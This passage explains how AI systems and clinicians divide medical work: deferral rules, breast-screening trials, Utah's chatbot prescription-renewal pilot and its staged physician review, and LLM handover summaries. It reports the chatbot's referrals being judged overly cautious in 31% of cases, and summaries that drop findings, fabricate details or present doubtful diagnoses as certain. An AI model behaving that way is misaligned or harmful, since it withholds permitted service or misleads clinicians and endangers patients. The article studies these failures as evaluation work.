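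Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, call it straightforward to give each part of a task to whichever partner does it better. The mathematics is short, but it is much harder to know whether the clinician or the AI system would do better on a patient whose diagnosis nobody has confirmed yet.

### The best rule

Computer scientists have long studied models that decline to answer when they are unsure. Methods before 2018 usually applied a fixed penalty for declining and did not account for who would answer instead. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) introduced "learning to defer", which counts the errors of the person who receives the case as well as those of the model. Mozannar and Sontag developed the idea in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020).

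Let *x* stand for everything the AI system has about a case. A passing rule *r*(*x*) equals 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if the AI system decides. The cost of asking the clinician is *c*, on a scale where one error costs 1. With every error weighted equally, training looks for the model and the passing rule that together give the lowest average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [AI system wrong] + *r*(*x*) × ([clinician wrong] + *c*)

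Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. If the AI system keeps the case, the expected loss is the probability that the AI system is wrong. If it passes the case on, the expected loss is the probability that the clinician is wrong, plus *c*. Choosing the smaller loss for every case gives the best rule:

*Pass case x to the clinician if P(clinician right on x) − c is greater than P(AI system right on x).*

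A cost of 0.02 means that passing on 100 cases is worthwhile only if it produces more than two extra correct answers. The table applies the rule to four invented cases and compares it with a simple confidence threshold, which passes on every case where the AI system is less than 80% likely to be right.

| Case | AI system right | Clinician right | Clinician minus cost | Best rule | Confidence threshold |
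|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | AI system decides | AI system decides |
| B | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.83 | Pass on | Pass on |
| C | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 | AI system decides | Pass on |
| D | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | Pass on | AI system decides |

The two rules agree on A and B. Case C might be a faint shadow that is hard for everyone, so passing it on, as the threshold does, takes a clinician's time and lowers accuracy. In case D the AI system is reliable enough that the threshold doesn't pass the case on, but the clinician is more reliable still, perhaps because the patient's history explains the finding. With 100 patients of each kind, both rules pass 200 of the 400 to a clinician. The best rule results in 344 correct judgements and the threshold in 332.

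Case C also shows a limit of the rule, which compares only the options its designers included. A doctor is unlikely to be satisfied with a 70% chance of being right, and the sensible response may be another test or a specialist's opinion.

A deferral rule based only on confidence treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose an AI system puts the probability of cancer at 8%. Clearing the patient would be right 92% of the time, so the system looks confident. But if a missed cancer does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, clearing the patient has an expected harm of 1.6 (0.08 × 20), compared with 0.92 (0.92 × 1) for a recall. The rule should compare the expected harm of each option instead of the chance of being right. Madras and colleagues' approach allows for this, but somebody has to choose how much weight to give each type of error.

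### Learning the rule from past cases

To apply the rule, a developer needs past cases that include both the correct answer and a clinician's answer. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass it on" as one more possible output, alongside the diagnoses. Training rewards the model for a correct diagnosis, and also for passing a case on when the clinician's recorded answer was right. They proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule. If clinicians reliably recognise one kind of fracture, the model can specialise in others.

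Many hospitals buy a finished AI system and can't retrain it. CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, leaves the existing system alone and learns only when to trust it. It doesn't need the images. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The hospital collects past cases with three facts about each: the AI system's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease.
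2. CoDoC compares how well the AI system and the clinicians did at each level of the score. Because few cases share exactly the same score, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.
3. It weighs missed disease against false alarms, using a setting that the developers can adjust.
4. It marks the range of scores where clinicians had the advantage.
5. The developers test different settings on separate cases and choose one.
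6. A new case whose score falls within the marked range goes to a clinician. Otherwise the AI system's answer stands.

An invented example with 10,000 scans shows what this can achieve.

| AI score | Scans | AI system right | Clinicians right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 6,000 | 99.5% | 98% | AI system |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 3,000 | 85% | 93% | Clinicians |
| Above 0.7 | 1,000 | 90% | 86% | AI system |

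The AI system alone would get 9,420 scans right and the clinicians alone 9,530. Together they get 9,660 right, and the clinicians read only 3,000 scans. They achieve this complementarity without having to overrule each other, so the clinicians' habit of rejecting good advice does no damage.

Dvijotham and colleagues found that, on archived scans from a UK breast-screening programme, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false positives than two radiologists with an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less work for clinicians. For tuberculosis, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed disease for three of the five commercial AI systems they tried. Both results come from simulations, so no radiologist received a queue of cases that CoDoC had selected, and the AI systems are now old. CoDoC also relies only on the AI system's score, so it can't distinguish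 between cases B and C in the first table, because the AI system is equally unsure about both, although only one suits the clinician.

### What newer methods add

Later work mostly addresses the assumptions of the early methods, which need a long record of each new clinician's answers before a model can learn that clinician's strengths. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) reduce this need by training a second model on a small number of a clinician's answers, then using it to estimate how that clinician would have answered the remaining cases. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor and colleagues, 2024) trains a system to adapt to a new clinician from a few examples of their work.

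Other methods choose among several people. Alves and colleagues (2024) assign cases to experts with different strengths, within limits on how many each can take, although they tested this on fraud detection. Montreuil and colleagues (2025) let the system consult several experts on one case, and more of them when the case is harder. That would suit case C, where neither the AI system nor one clinician is good enough. Most of these experiments use archived data or simulated experts, so they show that the algorithms can find a good division of work but don't establish that a hospital would achieve one in practice.

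### Breast screening

The evidence is much stronger for breast screening, because researchers have changed how radiologists work and counted the cancers that followed. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. The key outcome is interval cancer, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening appointment. Some of these cancers grew quickly after the screening, but the screening missed others.

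The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

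| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis found that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below the 20% increase the investigators had decided in advance to accept, so the trial met its goal of showing that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might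 never have caused harm.

MASAI supports using AI to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. But at least one radiologist, helped by the software, still read every woman's scan, so the trial can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of the software's marks on them.

The German PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues published in 2025, covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, of whom 260,739 were screened with AI support. The software labelled clearly unremarkable scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an adjusted increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rate did not rise. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the AI system, so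 some bias may remain even though the investigators adjusted for known differences.

PRAIM also gives some idea of what would happen if the software cleared scans by itself. It labelled about 57% of the scans in the AI group, or roughly 148,000, as normal. The radiologists nevertheless recalled about 1,900 of these women and found 20 cancers. Clearing those scans automatically would therefore have missed those 20 cancers, about one per 7,400 scans, and spared nearly 1,900 women a recall. The number missed could be higher, because the radiologists knew about the "normal" label, which may have made them less careful, and the study did not report interval cancers. The software's alerts also led to 204 diagnoses of cancers that radiologists had missed in their first judgement.

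The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, goes further by testing whether radiologists can skip the scans that the software scores as low-risk. An earlier simulation by Raya-Povedano and colleagues (2021), with nearly 16,000 women, suggested that this could cut the reading workload by about 70% without a detectable loss of sensitivity. The simulation included only 113 cancers, so it could easily have failed to detect a small increase in missed cases. To stop human reading altogether, a programme needs follow-up on interval cancers in very large numbers of women, because the errors that matter are rare.

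### Where deferral rules fail

The best rule requires accurate probabilities. A calibrated model is correct in 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 90%, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the AI system in case A gives a probability of 0.92 but is right in only 84% of such cases. Under the rule, the system keeps the case, although the clinician's 0.86, after the deduction for asking, is higher than the system's true 0.84. Nothing in the system's output would reveal the mistake. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) found that Mozannar and Sontag's method can give badly calibrated estimates of the clinician's accuracy, including "probabilities" above 1, and proposed a version that avoids this.

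The clinician's probability may also be an average across clinicians whose accuracy varies widely. Suppose one doctor is right on a certain kind of case 95% of the time and another 75%, for an average of 85%. If the AI system is right 80% of the time, the rule passes the case on (0.83 against 0.80). That is a good decision only if the first doctor is on duty.

Patients and equipment also change. De Vries and colleagues (2023) tested commercial breast-screening software on three years of scans from a UK programme. At the supplier's threshold, the software would have recalled 48% of the women. Adjusting the threshold to the local scans reduced this to 13%. When the programme updated the software on its X-ray machines, the AI recall rate roughly tripled, although the women had not changed. A deferral rule trained on the old scores would then have sent far too many cases to the radiologists.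 A fall in scores would be more dangerous, because cases that should have been passed on could stay with the AI system without being noticed. Hospitals therefore need to recheck the rule after every update and have clinicians read a random sample of the cases that the AI system keeps.

Another weak point is the assumption that clinicians will perform as well on a queue of hard, deferred cases as they did in the archive, which held an ordinary mix of mostly easy ones. Such a queue could help, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed fewer cancers when half of the scans contained one. But it could also produce more false alarms or tire clinicians out. In a test with wildlife photographs, Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that people judged the photographs more accurately if they were told that the AI system had deferred but were not shown its answer. This result shows that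 the clinician's accuracy isn't fixed and can depend on what they are told at handover.

Staff time is limited too, and the share of it that deferral saves is smaller than the share of cases it removes. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about two-fifths less time per scan on those labelled normal than on the rest. Removing those scans would have cut the number of readings by 57% but reading time by only about 44%. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of scans would leave the remaining radiologists with too little time for each difficult case.

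A clinic that can't review every case the rule passes on should rank them by how much the clinician adds, not by how unsure the AI system is. In the first table, B gains 15 percentage points from the clinician, D gains 7 and C loses 5. Mathematically, this means raising the cost *c* until the number of cases passed on matches the staff available. A patient such as D may then get the AI system's answer on a busy night but see a doctor on a quiet morning. A hospital may reasonably decide that some cases must always go to a clinician, however long the queue.

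### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, a deferral rule covers an action as well as a diagnosis. Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs a chatbot that can renew prescriptions a licensed clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms, and the parties signed it in October 2025 despite its title. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

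The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it can authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug at the same dose. It can't start a new treatment or change an existing one.

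The original list contained about 190 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It excluded controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also excluded all injectable drugs.

The chatbot must pass a request to a physician if the request falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information, exceeds a set level of complexity or suggests a complication from the medicine, or if there is a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time. This resembles a confidence threshold more than the best rule, since there is no mention in the agreement of estimating whether the physician would do better. A physician may add little with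 only the chatbot's notes, but a lot if they can telephone the patient or order a blood test.

The most important information may be missing from the software's input. If the question is unclear, a patient who takes a blood thinner may not mention black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the programme should depend on access to patients' health records. Such access would help the software identify cases it should pass to a clinician, even if its reasoning stayed the same.

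#### How much human review

Under the agreement, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and from then on they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Some news reports describe the plan differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, describes the first stage as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all.

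Reviewing 250 prescriptions per class would cover at least 2,250 prescriptions, because the drug list has at least nine classes. That is far more than a review of 250 patients would cover. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, many drugs might come up once or not at all, and results for antihistamines are weak evidence about blood thinners. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 per 1,000 patients (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

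#### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the programme only after its launch, wrote to the state on 20 April to recommend suspending it immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients without one could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' situations have often changed after six months (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

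The next day, the state refused to suspend the programme. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the chatbot performs the assessment the board wanted, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. It also said the programme would move to the next stage only after the first had been consistently safe. The last two points answer the demand for immediate suspension well, because patients were getting a physician's approval in the meantime, but they don't address the objection to the final stage, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without that approval.

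Doctronic also had little evidence about renewals when it began. Its proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old treatment has become unsafe. Perrone notes that company scientists wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told him that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim that had no real support.

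#### The first results

In the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare, the chatbot recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the chatbot's referrals for clinical reasons and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

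Of every 100 requests, the chatbot thus recommended about 72 for renewal, and the first physician would have held back six or seven of those. These cases matter most for safety because most of them would go straight to the pharmacy in the final stage. The 97% figure is limited as evidence of safety. A second physician apparently examined only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the procedure could correct unnecessary doubts but not catch renewals that the first physician had wrongly approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged the information that its chatbot had gathered, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent review.

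Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, told Perrone that the system had been too cautious, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more requests. If the company only lowers the threshold for approval, the system will make fewer unnecessary referrals but will also approve more requests that a physician would have stopped. To reduce both errors, the system has to get better at distinguishing those requests from the ones a physician would approve, for example by obtaining a missing laboratory result.

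In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that a person could exploit by deliberately misleading the system, though the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

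#### After October 2026

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but in October Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. By then the state had made some concessions, setting up a joint working group with the medical board and removing drugs from the list. Perrone mentions several removed drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.

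On 5 October the state announced three more pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will also renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its software can write a first prescription for mild or moderate acne. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that the state signed agreements with two large health systems to test AI tools, and that outside evaluators will oversee the work.

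Nolla's plan for reducing human review follows the same pattern as Doctronic's, with smaller numbers.

| Physician review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every patient | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample after that | 5–10% | At least 10% |

With no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3%. This is easier to accept for Nolla, which can prescribe only eight topical acne treatments, with redness, dryness and peeling as their likely side effects. The same uncertainty would be unacceptable for a blood thinner. Nolla also met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, which removes one weakness of the Doctronic data.

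## What gets lost when a case is handed over?

A deferral rule determines when a clinician takes over a case, but the clinician still has to understand the case. Handover is the transfer of a case, including information about it and responsibility for it, from one person or system to another. Clinicians hand over patients at every shift change and ward transfer, and these handovers were a common source of mistakes long before LLMs. According to *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, handovers from emergency departments to wards are difficult because the diagnosis is often uncertain, plans change quickly and staff have little time. Hospitals are now introducing LLMs that summarise the patient's record for whoever takes over.

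Suppose the 74-year-old woman with the white patch on her X-ray is now on a ward, and the day doctor goes home at 9 pm. The table shows what the night doctor needs.

| What a safe handover carries | For this patient | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Fever, low oxygen, antibiotics started at 6 pm | She gets her next dose too early |
| The uncertainty | Probably pneumonia, but the patch could be fluid from her heart failure | The night doctor treats only pneumonia |
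| What the team ruled out, and why | No blood clot in the lungs, because a scan was clear | She has the same scan again |
| What remains to be done | Heart ultrasound in the morning, and caution with fluids until then | She gets too much fluid overnight |
| Who is responsible | The night doctor, from 9 pm | Nobody acts on a blood result that arrives at 10 pm |

### Why a clinician called in late knows less

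Human-factors researchers describe what the night doctor needs as situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, apply them to handover. For this patient, they would be:

1. **Perception:** noticing the relevant facts, such as a fall in blood pressure.
2. **Comprehension:** understanding what they mean, for example that the infection may be spreading or her heart may be struggling.
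3. **Projection:** anticipating what comes next, such as fluid building up in her lungs if she gets too much through a drip.

A list of readings supports perception, but the night doctor still has to work out the rest. The day doctor could do this more easily, having seen the woman's swollen ankles and watched her breathing change over the afternoon.

People who only monitor an automated system lose situation awareness, which also makes them worse at detecting its errors. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is even worse for a doctor whom the software calls only when something goes wrong. A night doctor alerted at 3 am sees that the patient's blood pressure is low but hasn't followed its slow decline since midnight. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to build up a picture of the plant's state, but a doctor called to an emergency may have two minutes to do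 the same for a patient.

Most of the evidence for this problem comes from other industries. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinicians who used AI. None of the studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI outputs or the tendency to stop checking them.

### One night on the ward

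The day doctor's note reads, "Probable pneumonia. Cannot exclude fluid from heart failure. Heart ultrasound tomorrow. Careful with fluids." An LLM condenses the day's notes to "Pneumonia, on antibiotics. Known heart failure." This summary omits the doubt about the diagnosis and the resulting warning about fluids, although it adds no illness that was not in the notes.

At 3 am the woman's blood pressure falls. The night doctor reads the summary, concludes that the pneumonia is getting worse and quickly gives fluids through a drip, a usual treatment when a severe infection lowers blood pressure. If her heart is the problem, some of that fluid will end up in her lungs. The night doctor writes "worsening pneumonia" in the record, and the LLM includes this in the morning summary. It looks to the morning team as if two doctors have independently diagnosed pneumonia, although the night doctor took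 the diagnosis from the earlier summary.

Nothing in the summary was obviously wrong, so only the original note, the day doctor or a fresh examination could have revealed the mistake.

Errors can pass along a similar chain from an interpreter to an AI scribe, and they are easier to stop while the original is still available for comparison. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test in which two AI scribes wrote notes from simulated consultations containing 20 interpreting errors. One scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other carried 12. The first repeated eight of the ten mistranslations of the patient and the second repeated all ten, but they repeated only three and two of the ten mistranslations of the clinician, presumably because they had also recorded the clinician's own words.

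### How much AI summaries leave out

Omissions appear to be more common than hallucinations, which are statements the record doesn't support. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on AI summaries in their record system. The physicians mostly liked the summaries, but they reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations, according to a count in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026). The true number of omissions was probably higher, since a physician who relies on a summary may never learn what is missing from it. One hallucination changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe", which could lead to the wrong treatment.

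Lin and colleagues looked directly for omissions in Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 hospital stays. A separate program picked out ten sentences from each record that seemed important but missing from the summary, and two clinicians independently judged each one. In 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission. On average, both clinicians confirmed 2.8 omissions per summary and at least one of them confirmed 5.6, so they often disagreed about what belongs in a summary. They saw only suspected omissions, with no decoys, which may have made them too ready to confirm them. But they judged only ten sentences per stay, so they could have missed other omissions.

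Error rates from different studies can look contradictory because some count sentences and others count whole documents. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues that found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained a hallucination and 47% an omission. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are unrelated, about 45% of 40-sentence notes will contain at least one, which is close to the 42% in the emergency study. Even with newer models, a low error rate per sentence can still mean that a doctor who takes over 20 patients receives several faulty summaries.

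Clinicians make these mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a 2025 study, reviewers found inaccuracies in both kinds of summary and rated the AI-written one higher in 25 of 70 cases. One AI summary wrongly attributed an increase in a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug well, and the blood test that measures control hadn't been done. The next doctor could reasonably infer from the summary that the patient's diabetes was getting worse.

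*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, which found six omissions and one fabrication. Six physicians had also written their own notes on the cases with omissions, and 21 of these 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The investigators inferred that the missing items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but the overlap could also mean that clinicians and the LLM overlook the same things, so a clinician checking the draft would catch fewer omissions than expected. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

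### How doubt turns into certainty

Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested what happens to words such as "possible" and "cannot exclude" when LLMs write handover summaries. Three LLMs from 2025 summarised 1,200 clinical documents, with or without an instruction to preserve uncertainty. The documents contained 9,184 findings that the clinician had marked as uncertain, ruled out or still to be checked. The table averages the results across the three models.

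| What happened to every 100 findings | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the summary | 47 | 37 |
| Present, with the original level of certainty | 23 | 38 |
| Present as a definite statement | 21 | 16 |
| Present, but changed or unclear in some other way | 9 | 9 |

The instruction helped considerably, but fewer than four in ten findings kept their original meaning even with it. The errors ran mostly in one direction. The models rarely made a finding sound less certain than the clinician had, so a reader can't assume the errors will cancel out.

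A short summary has to leave out many negative results, so not every missing finding is a mistake. Du and colleagues' automatic matching could also miss a finding that a model had reworded, and in a check of 90 documents the original labels were about 82% accurate. They deliberately chose documents with many kinds of uncertainty and didn't test the model developers' most capable models, so the exact rates may not apply to a hospital's current software. When asked directly, one of the models identified the level of certainty correctly 78% of the time, which suggests that it often failed to preserve doubt it could recognise.

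Clinicians add some doubt when they edit AI drafts. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 62,811 sections of outpatient notes. In the passages they rewrote, clinicians added cautious wording to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. Most commonly, they replaced "likely" with "possibly". The comparison doesn't show whether the AI system had left out doubt that the clinician expressed during the visit, because some clinicians may prefer cautious wording, partly as legal protection.

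These clinicians could correct the drafts because they had just seen the patients. A night doctor reading a summary of the day doctor's notes doesn't know how sure the day doctor was. The best time to check the summary is therefore before the day doctor leaves.

### Who knows what, and who has checked?

The two doctors share the woman's care with other staff. A nurse knows that she is passing little urine, a physiotherapist has noticed that she gets breathless when she lies flat, and the monitoring software stores her blood pressure readings. Together, these facts suggest a heart problem, but no one has all of them.

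Psychologists use two ideas to explain how teams manage this. A shared mental model is a common understanding of the situation, including the goal and each person's role. If the whole team knows the diagnosis is still uncertain, the physiotherapist will see why breathlessness matters and report it. A transactive memory system is the team's knowledge of who knows what. The night doctor needn't remember every detail about the woman if they know to ask the physiotherapist about her breathing and the nurse about her urine.

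An AI system complicates both. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) argues that the team needs to understand accurately what information the system has and when to trust its output. On this ward, the staff would need to know whether the monitoring software also processes the doctors' notes. If they wrongly assume that it does, they may take the absence of an alert to mean that the software has already accounted for her heart failure.

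A summary can also go unchecked. The day doctor may assume the night doctor will read the full notes, while the night doctor assumes the day doctor checked the summary. The nurse may assume a doctor has approved any summary in the record. This resembles what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where people are less likely to act because they think someone else will.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doctor who knows the check is their job does it 80% of the time, so 20% of summaries go unchecked. If three people share the job and each checks only 30% of the time, about 34% go unchecked (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), which makes the patient less safe than when one doctor was responsible.

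### Teams with an AI-driven ventilator

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 doctors and nurses from a Swiss intensive care unit, working in 45 teams of four. Each team treated a mannequin for one of three life-threatening emergencies: a heart attack, severe injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI system was a ventilator that continually adjusts itself to the patient's breathing. All participants had used it for at least six months.

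Two doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment from video, using a checklist of 29 to 34 items. The investigators then split the teams at the median score. The higher-performing teams differed from the others in what tended to happen immediately after they consulted the ventilator or asked each other for information, but they did not do either significantly more often. In the table, a score above 1.96 means the second behaviour followed the first more often than expected by chance, and a score below −1.96 means it followed less often.

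| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator, then proposing a new explanation | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator, then voicing a doubt | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague, then proposing a new explanation | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague, then voicing a doubt | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In a better team, someone might look at the ventilator's data and object that the breaths were too shallow for the suspected diagnosis. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to disagree with a colleague when they can point to the machine. The result also fits the idea of transactive memory, because these teams seem to have treated the ventilator as a source of information that no one on the team had.

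However, the study can't show that using the ventilator in this way improved the teams' performance. Teams that already understood the patient well might have found it easier to spot readings that didn't fit. There was also no group without the ventilator, and the investigators note that teams could solve the cases without its information. The negative results for colleagues may partly reflect how conversation works, since a question is usually followed by an answer and the analysis counted only the next behaviour. All the participants came from one hospital. The ventilator also only displayed data, whereas an LLM that proposes a plausible diagnosis might discourage doubts instead of prompting them.

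Few studies have examined teams in this way. Most of the experiments on appropriate reliance paired one clinician with one AI system, and Shaikh and Eppich still describe the science of human-AI teams as in its infancy. They cite research in which people teamed with an AI agent fell back on brief, task-focused exchanges. If clinical teams do the same, they may be less likely to mention facts like the physiotherapist's observation.

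### What helps, and what it costs

The best-supported remedy is a standard format for handovers, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) or I-PASS (illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver). For the woman, the contingency plan might be "if her blood pressure falls, examine her heart before giving fluids". Bishop and colleagues report that medical errors and preventable harm fell significantly after hospitals introduced such programmes, including I-PASS in children's medicine. But those handovers were between people. Filling in the form makes a doctor think about what could go wrong overnight, and some of that benefit may disappear if an LLM fills it in.

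In the last step of I-PASS, a form of read-back, the receiver repeats the main points so that the sender can correct them. If the night doctor had said "pneumonia, on antibiotics, nothing else to worry about", the day doctor would have objected. Read-back works only if the sender knows the patient. An LLM that produced the faulty summary may well confirm it, especially since some LLMs readily adopt a clinician's opinion.

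A hospital can also assign each check to a named person, for example by having the day doctor approve every summary before leaving. This should stop staff from assuming that someone else has done the check, but the named person can still miss errors. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, a patient-safety researcher at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said that in simulations, 75% of physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed an error in the draft. A named checker therefore needs time and a specific task, such as comparing the diagnosis in the summary with the one in the last full note.

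Software could do part of this work. Lin and colleagues built an omission detector that learned from 5,000 hospital stays which facts clinicians usually put in their summaries. It flags such facts when an AI summary leaves them out. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents. However, the detector may not flag facts that clinicians routinely omit, because it learned from their summaries. It could also fail to notice when a summary drops a clinician's doubt, because a summary that mentions "pneumonia" might count as covering a note that said "possible pneumonia".

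Bishop and colleagues combined a computer's log of a task with the departing worker's own account and recorded where each fact came from. In 13 test cases, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained much less false information than summaries an LLM wrote from the same material. The task was not medical and nobody took over from the reports, so the benefit to a receiver is an estimate. The workers' accounts contained advice on strategy that the logs lacked, which is a good reason to keep a few sentences in the day doctor's own words next to any AI summary.

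Alerts and summaries should also state what is not yet known, and word it carefully, because clinicians may read very little of the text. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through written cases and found that they often scanned an LLM's answer for one detail that confirmed their view, then moved on. The clinicians also disliked probabilistic language. "Heart failure not excluded, ultrasound at 9 am", placed right beside the diagnosis, may therefore work better than "pneumonia 70%". This design is sensible to try but unproven, since the study had only 12 participants and did not test this wording.

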